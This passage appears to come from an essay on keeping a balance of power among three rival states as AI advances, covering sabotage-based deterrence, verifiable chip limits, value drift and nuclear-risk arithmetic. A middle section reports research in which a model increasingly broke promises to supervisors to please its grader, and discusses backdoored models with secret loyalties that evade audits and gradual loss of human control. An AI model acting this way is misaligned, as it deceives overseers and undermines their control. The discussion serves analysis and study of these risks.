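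As with an automatic treaty enforcer, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if real bids were rare. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and that C's spies recognise 90% of the real bids but also mistake 20% of the harmless projects for bids. If C attacks after every alarm, about 81% of its attacks will hit harmless projects. More rivals increase the risk to harmless projects, because each rival can attack alone. If each has an independent 10% chance of attacking a particular harmless project, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 57% with eight.

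### Where to draw the line

C also has to decide how much progress is too much. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends distinguishing "destabilizing" projects from acceptable ones, such as data centres that run consumer services, and agreeing on the escalation ladder beforehand. But in the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way.

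Fully automated AI research seems the most natural red line, but a developer could approach it gradually. If the developer automates another 5% of its research every few months, no single step may seem worth a confrontation. METR found that people were still in charge of Anthropic's research, but saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own.

Brundage's approach would make the line less arbitrary. He wants countries to agree on safety and security standards first and set specific penalties for specific violations, starting with measures such as cutting off chips or trade. A coalition would threaten military action only in extreme cases. C would then be enforcing a published rule, which A might find less alarming than an attack based on C's private fears.

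### Speed and retaliation

Suppose C's spies need four months to discover a dangerous project, its government needs two months to decide what to do, and its hackers need three months to get into A's systems. C can then act after nine months, which is soon enough if the project takes 18 months. If A doubles its pace, the project also takes nine months and C has no margin left. At ten times the original pace, A would finish in less than two months.

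Preparing cyberattacks in advance, as *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, advises, would save C three months. But A might discover the hackers in its systems and conclude that an attack had already begun. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks rapid progress could be safer, because the longer rivals are unsure of each other's capabilities, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Her argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress, which METR's experience with Anthropic gives reason to doubt.

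A might also retaliate. Suppose that A's dominance would mean a loss of 80 for C and that the project has a 25% chance of producing it. C's expected loss from leaving the project alone is then 20. Sabotage would certainly stop the project but would carry a 10% risk of a war in which C would lose 90, an expected loss of 9, so C should sabotage the project. If the project had only a 10% chance of success, C's expected loss from leaving it alone would be 8, and waiting would be slightly better. C therefore has a reason to wait until the project looks more likely to succeed, when there may be little time left to stop it.

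A can take advantage of this by announcing that it will treat any attack on its data centres as an act of war. If that raises the risk that sabotage leads to war from 10% to 30%, C's expected loss from sabotage is 27, more than the 20 it expects to lose from the project itself, so C is deterred from the sabotage it was relying on to deter A.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to limit this danger, including clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities, and cyberattacks that leave few traces. Training runs often go wrong unpredictably, so A might never know that C had interfered. This secrecy protects C from retaliation but makes the attack a poor warning. If A blames the failed run on faulty software, it learns nothing about C's resolve. If it suspects sabotage, it may blame B.

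Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection adds that leaders will act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. C might attack because it wrongly expects A's project to produce a decisive weapon. The case for MAIM is strongest when sabotage is quiet, reversible and directed at a project that several countries have agreed is dangerous, and weakest when C has to bomb a data centre based on its own guess.

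### If superintelligence changes the rules first

Even well-designed deterrence might come too late. Pruet and colleagues note that Cold War strategists needed decades of work, entire new disciplines and a good deal of luck to develop theirs. A superintelligent system might repair damage from sabotage as quickly as C could inflict it, hide copies of itself, deceive C's spies or design weapons nobody had planned for. If A lost control of the system, threatening A's leaders would no longer help, because they couldn't order it to stop.

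Fearon warns against assuming that an AI system could do anything physics doesn't forbid. On that assumption, the threats would be endless and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately. He suggests looking for limits on what such a system could do. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no AI system can know the route before the order goes out unless it can spy on the toss. Factories also take time to build, however good the design.

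These limits make instant conquest less likely, but MAIM still wouldn't work once a superintelligent system exists. Hendrycks and colleagues more or less accept this, since they plan to stop the project before it gets that far. They think that people who started an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. MAIM has to work every time, because the rivals of a superintelligence might not be able to recover from a single failure. Nuclear powers, by contrast, can respond to a better missile shield by building more missiles.

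### Limits that others could check

If sabotage is too uncertain, A could try to prove that its AI projects won't upset the balance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests fitting AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could confirm what the chip had been doing without revealing trade secrets, and could block forbidden computations.

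They distinguish two promises a state might back up this way. A balance-of-power guarantee limits how far any state can get ahead. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but forbids it from threatening the others' independence, for example by developing technology that would defeat their nuclear deterrents.

A would prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. C should be wary because, much like Powell's declining states, it has the most bargaining power now. Nobody can list every invention that might threaten C's submarines in 30 years, and by then C would be too far behind to demand better terms.

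Balance-of-power guarantees are easier to check, but each has a weakness. States could cap the computing power that goes into a model, but researchers would keep finding better methods. If those methods became twice as efficient every year, a project could get 32 times as much out of the same computing power after five years. A cap on measured abilities would deal with this, but only if developers couldn't cheat on the tests. States could also agree to share their best models, though a country with more chips could still run more copies.

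Aarne and Petrie's mutual veto is closer to MAIM. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power, which Aarne and Petrie describe as a less explosive version of the same standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch. With three powers, much depends on how many must agree to a shutdown. If any one can shut down another's chips, C can stop A alone, but it can also use the switch for blackmail. If two must agree, B and C can stop A, but A and B can disable C's chips and demand its territory. If all three must agree, A can block any action against itself. Requiring two seems the least bad choice if the switch covers only the most advanced projects, so that losing them wouldn't leave C defenceless.

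The powers could avoid many of these disputes by moving all their most advanced work into one shared project. Aarne and Petrie list this option but acknowledge that it would be politically demanding. Whoever controlled the project would have enormous power, and if the project ever became able to overrule its members, it would be close to becoming a singleton.

All these schemes depend on trustworthy chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely inspecting one chip in every thousand, chosen at random. If A had tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but with 100 chips the chance would fall to about 10%. Inspection at this rate is a fairly good safeguard against secret large-scale training, which needs many chips, but a weaker one against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model. A state that found a flaw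 shared by every chip could also exploit it to escape the rules while using its veto to block a repair.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, the first of which would focus on whether people can monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay published eight days earlier by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

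OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. An agreed figure could give C the clear red line that MAIM lacks. But perplexity is an incomplete measure of power, since a developer can make a model more useful by giving it better tools, training it on particular tasks or running more copies.

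The proposal also specifies no threshold, inspector or penalty. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, along with a possible cap on annual growth in AI capability. The new proposal mainly addresses companies, and a government that wanted dominance could continue in its own laboratories.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. It also says it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A, B and C would face the same uncertainty about one another's secret projects, and a power that paused while another continued could lose its independence.

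## What research aimed at dominance costs the state that does it

A power that keeps up its research to protect its independence may lose what it wanted that independence for. If B won control of all 300 units of resources but gave up its founders' elections, religion or way of life to do it, those founders would hardly call that a success.

A state that wants dominance has to keep inventing, because rivals respond to each new weapon. Inventions can change what a state values, often in ways that nobody planned. Any state that wants to keep its present values therefore has a reason not to seek dominance, even if it expects to succeed. If A, B and C all gave this reason enough weight, the balance between them might last without spies or sabotage.

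*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes two ways in which technology has changed values. A technology can favour some values over others, because the groups that hold them grow stronger or because other groups copy whatever works. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. A technology can also change which ideas spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism.

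Fast invention may also protect values because, as Assadi argues, competition needs time to weed out practices that put a state at a disadvantage, and which practices those are changes with technology. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks they could compete better if they didn't. But the protection lasts only as long as the rapid change does, and a late agreement can't undo the drift in values that has already happened. If the three powers race for 50 years and then stop, the race will have shaped the values of the people who negotiate the settlement.

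### New arguments and old commitments

Research produces new information and arguments, which can change people's goals. Suppose state B's constitution gives every citizen a vote, and B's scientists learn to copy human minds into computers. If each copy gets a vote, whoever owns the most computers can win an election. If the copies get none, B is denying the vote to minds that remember being citizens. B's founders never considered the question, and either answer changes what B means by democracy.

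B's AI systems could have the same problem. Their designers must define goals in terms of concepts such as "citizen" or "harm", and a system's understanding of those concepts may shift as it learns. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning could change them even if every computer works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues think such drift might be exceptionally rare, but they see no way to be confident of that.

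### AI systems with goals of their own

B's AI systems may never have shared its goals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build AI far more intelligent than people has three dangers. As in earlier arms races, a rival may win or the race may start a war. The third danger is new: people may lose control of the AI, which could then rule the winner as well as the losers. Racing makes this more likely because it tempts each side to cut corners on safety.

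A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, gives some evidence of how the problem could begin. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look the same to anyone watching the model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

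To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

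| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Tests of programming style showed a similar trend. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, while its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

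These versions had no safety training, and o3 dates from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a finished model breaks promises. The trend is more worrying, because a state in a race has a reason to train harder for capability and spend less time on safety. The late version was also very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A model like that would look loyal to B as long as B's people could check its work. Once the research became too advanced for them to check, the model would have no particular reason to do what B wanted. More training might not fix this, because the model may learn only what graders reward in the situations it has met.

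B could also lose control without any system misbehaving. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people gradually handing over decisions to AI, either to save money or to keep up with competitors who have already done so. B's generals might let AI choose which intelligence reports they read, and later which targets to watch. They may not notice how much they have given up until they want to overrule the system and no person understands the work.

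### Power for those who run the research

Even if AI is perfectly obedient, it may obey the wrong people. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies will probably gain political and economic power, and that their leaders tend to believe in building advanced AI and to expect to benefit from it personally. The companies could use persuasive AI to win public support for continuing to build it. One AI company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site that attacks critics. If B depends on such a company to keep up with A, the company may be able to shift B's priorities without breaking any law.

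A coup would be quicker. Coups have usually needed soldiers to take part or at least stand aside, and plotters could never be sure they would. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters only need those systems to obey them. A 2025 study of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson and colleagues identified secret loyalties as one of the risk factors. A model with a secret loyalty serves its official owner in nearly every situation but helps somebody else when it matters.

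*AI Integrity* (2026) argues that company executives may be most tempted to plant a backdoor after a sudden jump in capability, especially if the technology has moved faster than the rules for overseeing it. A foreign state might also try, for example by tampering with another country's military drones so that they work normally in tests but refuse to attack anything carrying the foreign state's markings.

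Secret loyalties are hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports audits of test models of three sizes that were built to have secret loyalties. The auditors did not look inside the models. Knowing whom a model served helped them, but their overall success rate was still low. Checking the training data worked better and reliably picked out the planted examples.

Auditors may learn little about a model's loyalties from its behaviour. If a loyalty affects one situation in 10,000 and auditors try 1,000 situations at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. B would do better to guard the training data, though that won't help if the plotter controls it.

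*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) extends the worry to a race that the United States wins without any plot. Americans who favour racing usually want to protect liberal democracy from a Chinese victory. But a few people would control the winning system, and democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence. The paper argues that democracy would probably not survive. That seems too confident, because Congress and the courts could impose controls before anyone finished the system. However, they would have to act during the race, when the government would have the strongest excuse for secrecy.

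### The garrison state

People worried about what arms races do to the countries in them long before AI. In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a possible future in which soldiers replace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. In such a state, "All social change is translated into battle potential." Officers learn to run factories and manage public opinion. Everyone has a duty to work, and those who refuse must obey or die. Rival parties disappear, and any assembly that remains meets briefly each year to approve the leaders' decisions. Incomes become somewhat more equal, because bombing puts everyone in danger and the rulers need to keep up morale.

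Lasswell offered the garrison state as a probable picture, not a forecast. Its rulers use war scares to make people accept fewer consumer goods. He thought the scares would wear off if no war followed, and the rulers might then want some bloodshed. But the most senior officers would have comfortable lives to lose and might prefer parades to fighting, so it is unclear whether three garrison states would fight more often than three ordinary ones.

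The Cold War was later a rough test of the idea. Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, examines how the United States raised money and recruits and directed arms production, military research and supporting industries, mostly between 1945 and 1961. In each area, influential people wanted a more powerful and intrusive state than the one that emerged. Friedberg attributes much of this outcome to the separation of powers, which obstructed them, and to a widespread belief in limiting government, which some of the highest officials shared.

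The political scientist Stephen Krasner has suggested a different explanation, that nuclear weapons allowed even a weak government to have a formidable military. Friedberg replies that some serious plans for using nuclear weapons would have required a much stronger state, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons but responded very differently. The American state still grew a great deal. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg's view with the common academic opinion that a garrison state did emerge, citing the historian Michael Hogan as an example. Hogan accepts that things could have been much worse, so part of the disagreement is over how much militarisation counts as a garrison state.

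Friedberg's most important claim for a long standoff is that limiting the state helped the United States win. He argues that this protected its economy, its technological lead and public support for the contest, and that it outlasted a much more centralised rival. If this is generally true, A, B and C can compete without becoming garrison states, and any that becomes one may be at a disadvantage.

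One contest is limited evidence for that conclusion, though. The United States faced few immediate military threats in its first 150 years, so it had time to develop without a strong central state. B has a stronger neighbour and may have no such tradition. AI could also weaken the restraints Friedberg describes. A government that relies on machines to fight needs fewer recruits, and one that owns very productive machines needs less tax, so voters and legislators would have less to withhold.

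### How an institution could prevent drift

Finnveden and colleagues think that a powerful enough institution could stop its values from changing. They count an event as lock-in if it leaves far fewer long-term outcomes likely than before. Examples would be human extinction, or a point after which no powerful group is likely to adopt values outside a narrow range.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could help an institution preserve much more than a written constitution does. The institution could store whole minds that understood its founders' wishes and could apply them to new cases. It could also keep copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular item wrong, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

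Stored values still need somebody to act on them faithfully. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards, each with a weak point.

| Safeguard | What the institution does | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Starts fresh copies of the original AI system for important decisions, and often returns working systems to a tested state | A fresh copy has to learn about a changed world before it can judge, and learning may change it |
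| Supervision | Has systems that have learned less check the work of systems that have learned more | The supervisor may not understand the work |
| Testing | Puts systems through simulated crises and examines their internal workings | The testers may be unable to simulate some situations |
| Majority votes | Asks many systems with slightly different histories to judge independently | Systems with a shared weakness can all go wrong together |
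| Halting inquiry | Avoids arguments, technologies or whole fields that might change its values | The institution may never discover its own mistakes |

To detect drift, the institution could give the same evidence to several fresh copies in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the evidence would be influencing them. The institution could also describe an experienced system's plans to a less experienced copy and see whether the copy objected. Testing works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, because they can then tell which clues would reveal to the system that it is being tested. A state that uses AI to build ever more capable AI loses that advantage, unless it improves its systems in small steps and has several testers check each new one.

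Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. They argue that many human regimes are already quite stable, even though their members often have other goals and nobody can reset them or read their minds. An institution could also halt inquiry if its other safeguards failed. If an argument kept unsettling its AI systems, it could refuse to consider that argument and choose an option that is safe but not ideal. This makes them especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which wouldn't require any progress. They admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift, and that some of these methods would be seriously unethical if AI systems have interests of their own.

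The safeguards would be slow and expensive, which is why the case assumes a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution can forbid others to use less careful AI, so its own AI doesn't have to be efficient. B can't stop A from using less careful AI. If safeguards take up 30% of B's research effort, B makes seven years' progress in a decade while A, which skips them, makes ten. B also can't easily stop a line of research, because A may build whatever B refuses to study.

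B could therefore adopt the full set of safeguards only after it had won, and by then its values might already have changed. The safeguards would protect the values B had at that point. If only half of its original values had survived the race, B would lock in that half together with whatever had replaced the rest.

The three powers could avoid this by adopting the safeguards together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, much like Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots. An enforced compromise would remove the pressure to cut corners.

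### How much drift B could accept

The following illustration uses invented numbers. B holds 100 of the 300 units, or one third. It counts control of the whole world as 1 and its present share, with its values intact, as 1/3. If B stops its research, it keeps that 1/3. If it continues, it has a 20% chance of dominance and otherwise keeps its share, so it can expect to control

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.467

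of the world. Let k be the fraction of what B now values that would survive the research. Continuing is then worth 0.467k to B, and this is more than 1/3 only if k is above 71%.

Now suppose that A will make a bid whatever B does, also with a 20% chance of success. Only one bid can succeed, and B gets nothing if A wins. If B stops, it can expect 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.267. If B continues, it wins 20% of the time, loses everything 20% of the time and keeps its third the other 60%, which comes to 0.4. Dividing 0.267 by 0.4 gives a new threshold of 67%.

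The threshold falls only slightly because B's research does not protect B in this example. A is just as likely to win whether B continues the research or stops. Other changes affect the threshold more.

| Change to the original example | Share of its values B must keep for research to pay |
|---|---|
| No change | Over 71% |
| A bids regardless | Over 67% |
| A and C both bid regardless, each with a 20% chance | Over 60% |
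| A failed bid cuts B's share from a third to a quarter | Over 83% |
| B values the whole world only twice as much as its present share | Over 83% |

A state that mainly wants to be left alone should therefore be much less willing to gamble than one that wants as much of the world as it can get. Weak states have more reason to gamble than strong ones. In the original example, the threshold for C, which has 80 units and the same 20% chance, is about 65%, compared with 77% for A.

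Gradual losses can also add up. If B loses 1% of what it values to research each year, it falls below the 71% threshold after 34 years. At 5% a year, it takes seven years.

However, B couldn't measure k, and the people best placed to estimate it would be those running the research, who have an interest in a high estimate. The calculation also assumes that B's values would stay fixed if it stopped the research. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If B would keep only 90% of its values without the research, the threshold drops from 71% to 64%.

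### A rival that doesn't mind changing

Restraint appeals only to states that care about keeping their values. A's leaders may want power for themselves, or expect to die before any drift matters. For them the threshold is zero. If B stops, their chance of winning may also rise. Suppose A has a 40% chance of dominance if B stops and a 20% chance if B continues. Before counting any loss of its values, B can then expect 0.2 by stopping and 0.4 by continuing, so it should continue even if it will lose nearly half of what it values.

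One indifferent power can therefore push the others into research they would rather avoid, and over a very long period competition may favour states whose values call for expansion. But instead of bidding for dominance, B could work on quieter submarines or on ways to inspect A's projects, and either would probably need less powerful AI. B would then give up its 20% chance of winning everything, but it would also risk less drift.

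B may also be wrong to assume that A is indifferent to the risks. If B speeds up on that assumption, A may decide that it can't risk being careful. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race.

### When drift is moral progress

Many governments of 1800 would have regarded the abolition of slavery as value drift because they would not have endorsed it, but few people today would call it a loss. If research improves B's moral understanding, some of the values it gives up may be mistaken, and locking in its values too early would have left B stuck with those mistakes.

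Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could reasonably block all changes except those from a few sources it had accepted in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. B could then change its mind without competition driving the change. B would find it hard to tell a good argument from a manipulative one, especially if it comes from an AI system that is better at persuasion than anyone in B.

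Assadi gives several reasons why people's moral views might also converge. Many apparent disagreements about values may really be about facts, which better evidence would settle. There may be moral truths that people can discover, much as they discover physics. Even without such truths, people who thought carefully for long enough might reach similar conclusions.

Convergence would give B less to fear from drift, but also less to gain from dominance, because A and C would end up wanting much the same things. Suppose B thinks that resources in its rivals' hands do 60% as much good as the same resources in its own. With no rival bidding, B's present position is worth

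1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 ≈ 0.733

and a bid pays only if B keeps more than 89% of its values, up from 71%. The hope of moral progress therefore favours a bid only if the research itself brings the progress, and research on weapons seems an unlikely way to learn ethics.

### Competing without changing

The AI researcher Paul Christiano hopes to separate competition from deliberation, by which he means working out what we want and settling our disagreements. People would let AI systems earn money, fight and protect them, and would take their time deciding what to do with the results. B's AI systems could build up its resources for 50 years while its citizens went on living and arguing much as they do now. If the systems competed equally well whatever the citizens eventually decided, B would not need to change its values to keep up.

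If this worked, k would stay close to 100% and most of the case for restraint would disappear. But B would need AI systems that reliably did what its people intended, even when nobody could check. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that training for capability alone produces such systems. Christiano accepts that AI with the wrong goals would make the problem worse, because the best way to compete might then be to hand power to systems that would also compete with their owners.

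A could also manipulate B's citizens through the conversations they need to have with outsiders to learn and settle disputes. Cutting off contact might make them safer, but they would learn less. B's AI systems may face situations so strange that they can't tell what B would want, and would have to ask before B had decided.

Competition can also correct mistakes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated the idea with Christiano, points out that Enlightenment habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match the conquerors' living standards. Without that pressure, a society might drift into bad habits of thought and never recover. Christiano roughly guesses that humanity will lose about 20% of the future's potential value by deliberating badly, and Dai thinks the loss could easily exceed 50%. These figures don't measure how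 research affects B's values, but if Dai is right, a peaceful B that was safe from all its rivals might still lose most of the future's potential value through bad deliberation.

Deliberation is also slower than competition between AI systems. While B's citizens were still debating, A might become so powerful that it no longer needed their agreement. Both A and B would have preferred to promise each other decent treatment earlier, when neither knew who would win. Christiano suggests that they could quickly make a minimal agreement and settle the details later, but he doesn't claim to have a real solution. The winner would also have to keep the agreement after becoming strong enough to break it.

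## How small the yearly risk must be for stability to last

If the chance of a catastrophic war, or of a major power's elimination, is 1% every year, a standoff will probably fail within a century. Its chance of lasting 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.004%.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
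|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the yearly risk is ten times smaller, stability can last about ten times as long with the same probability. At the 0.09% yearly accident rate that C might accept in a doomsday device, the chance of a thousand years without an accident would be only 41%.

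### What "indefinitely" requires

Stability can last for ever only if the yearly risk keeps falling. Under any constant risk, however small, the chance that stability survives falls towards zero. At one in a million a year, that chance drops to a half after about 693,000 years.

Suppose the yearly risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 13%. Most of the danger comes early, since the chance of surviving the first century is 37% and the chance of surviving the first two is 22%. If the risk halves every decade instead, the chance of surviving indefinitely rises to 82%.

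More generally, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the risk in each year, given survival until then. The chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

As long as no year's risk is 100%, this product stays above zero if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. When the yearly risks are small, the product is close to e^(−S), where S is that sum and e is about 2.718. In the example where the risk halves every century, S is about 2. For a 90% chance of lasting forever, S can't be more than about 0.105, and a constant risk of 1% a year reaches that total in under 11 years.

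The yearly risk can keep falling and still fall too slowly for stability to last. Suppose it is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving T years is then 99/(99 + T), which is 50% after a century, 9% after a thousand years and 1% after ten thousand. It approaches zero as T grows.

Few people need a guarantee that stability will last forever, but even a 90% chance of it lasting a million years requires an average yearly risk of about one in ten million.

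### Estimates of the risk of nuclear war

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can work out the risk by counting past cases. Researchers have mostly asked experts or built models.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The paper also lists earlier surveys, including one from 1997 in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 29% for the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047.

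The online prediction platform Metaculus commissioned the forecast in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

*Time to nuclear Armageddon* compares several other estimates. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman multiplied the frequency of crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by the chance that such a crisis would escalate to full nuclear war. In 2013 Anthony Barrett and colleagues modelled how a false alarm could start a war between the United States and Russia, and their estimates varied very widely.

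| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance of 1,000 years without it if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% | 0.1% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Nuclear war | 0.02% to 0.5% | 82% to 0.7% |
| Barrett, 2013 | Nuclear war | 0.0001% to 7% | 99.9% to almost zero |
| Professional forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 3% |
| Experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 8% |
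| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 60% |

None of these forecasters predicted that the rate would stay the same for a thousand years, and the events they considered differ a good deal. A single nuclear attack on a battlefield would count in the first row but not in the last two. Barrett's upper figure can't have been a constant rate, because at 7% a year the chance of a nuclear war within 70 years would be 99%. Still, none of the surveys supports the idea that today's arrangements, left alone, would probably last for thousands of years.

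Experts don't agree more closely when asked about a particular crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts considered imaginary crises involving the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The experts estimated the chance of each further escalation, including a nuclear alert, regional nuclear use and, finally, a nuclear attack on an American state.

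Experts' estimates of the chance that one of the China crises would lead to all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out war would come after 11 seconds on average by one expert's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The gap is so wide partly because each estimate is the product of the chances of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets one in ten billion.

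When experts disagree this much, averaging their estimates of the yearly risk can greatly understate the chance of long-run survival. Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, and a steady risk at that level would leave only a 0.6% chance of surviving a thousand years. The actual chance is about 45%, because there is an even chance that the risk is 0.01%, in which case survival is very likely. Long-run survival therefore depends mostly on how likely it is that the yearly risk is very low, which the average doesn't show.

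### What near-accidents can show

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* recounts two well-known scares. In 1961 an American bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An official report later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. In 1960 early-warning systems detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, cited by Rethink Priorities).

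The world may have been lucky to survive near-accidents like these, but their number reveals surprisingly little about the yearly risk. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. That record alone rules out, with 95% confidence, only a constant risk above roughly 3.7% a year. Suppose there were 60 near-accidents in that time. Since none led to war, the chance that any one of them would do so is probably below 5%. At three near-accidents every four years, the limit on the yearly risk is again about 3.7%. If there had been 600, the limit on the chance of war from each one would be about ten times lower, and the limit on the yearly risk would be the same.

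To learn more, investigators have to find out how close each incident came to disaster. If three of a bomb's four safety devices failed, engineers know those three are faulty and can replace them. Such incidents are better evidence about how weapons go wrong than about how often wars start. Even a full explosion at Goldsboro might not have started a war. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought an accidental nuclear explosion would not change the risk of a catastrophe by 2045.

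More surprisingly, the median participant thought the same about missile submarines becoming easier to detect, even though a state's ability to retaliate depends heavily on those submarines. The participants may have expected any improvement in detection to be modest, or thought that other weapons would make up for it.

### What could make the risk fall

Better control of weapons is the most practical way to lower the yearly risk. Williams and colleagues asked experts about six policies, including a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off by mistake. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. The experts gave the network and the reviews each only a 15% chance of happening.

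Another way to reduce the risk is to discourage countries from putting nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshops estimated that if an adversary of the United States alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Governments have a fair amount of experience with alerts but none with limiting a nuclear war.

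Halving the experts' 0.25% yearly risk would raise the chance of a thousand years without a catastrophe from 8% to 28%. That is a worthwhile gain, but the yearly risk would still be constant, so its sum over all future years would still be infinite. To make the sum finite, A, B and C would have to keep reducing the risk. Suppose they start at 0.25% a year and add a new safeguard every century, each of which independently stops 90% of the failures that get past the others. The chance that they never have a catastrophe is then about 76%.

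The benefit of adding safeguards depends mostly on their failing independently. If 1% of the original failures would defeat every possible safeguard, the risk can never fall below 0.0025% a year, and the chance of lasting 100,000 years is less than 10%. Such a failure could come from a software fault that all the safeguards share, or from a leader who wants a war.

Technological maturity would end the development of new safety technology as well as new weapons, so any remaining risk might be permanent. Maturity would be enough for lasting stability only if the final technology allowed practically perfect control, or if people could keep reducing the risk by improving their institutions.

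### Distance and defence in space

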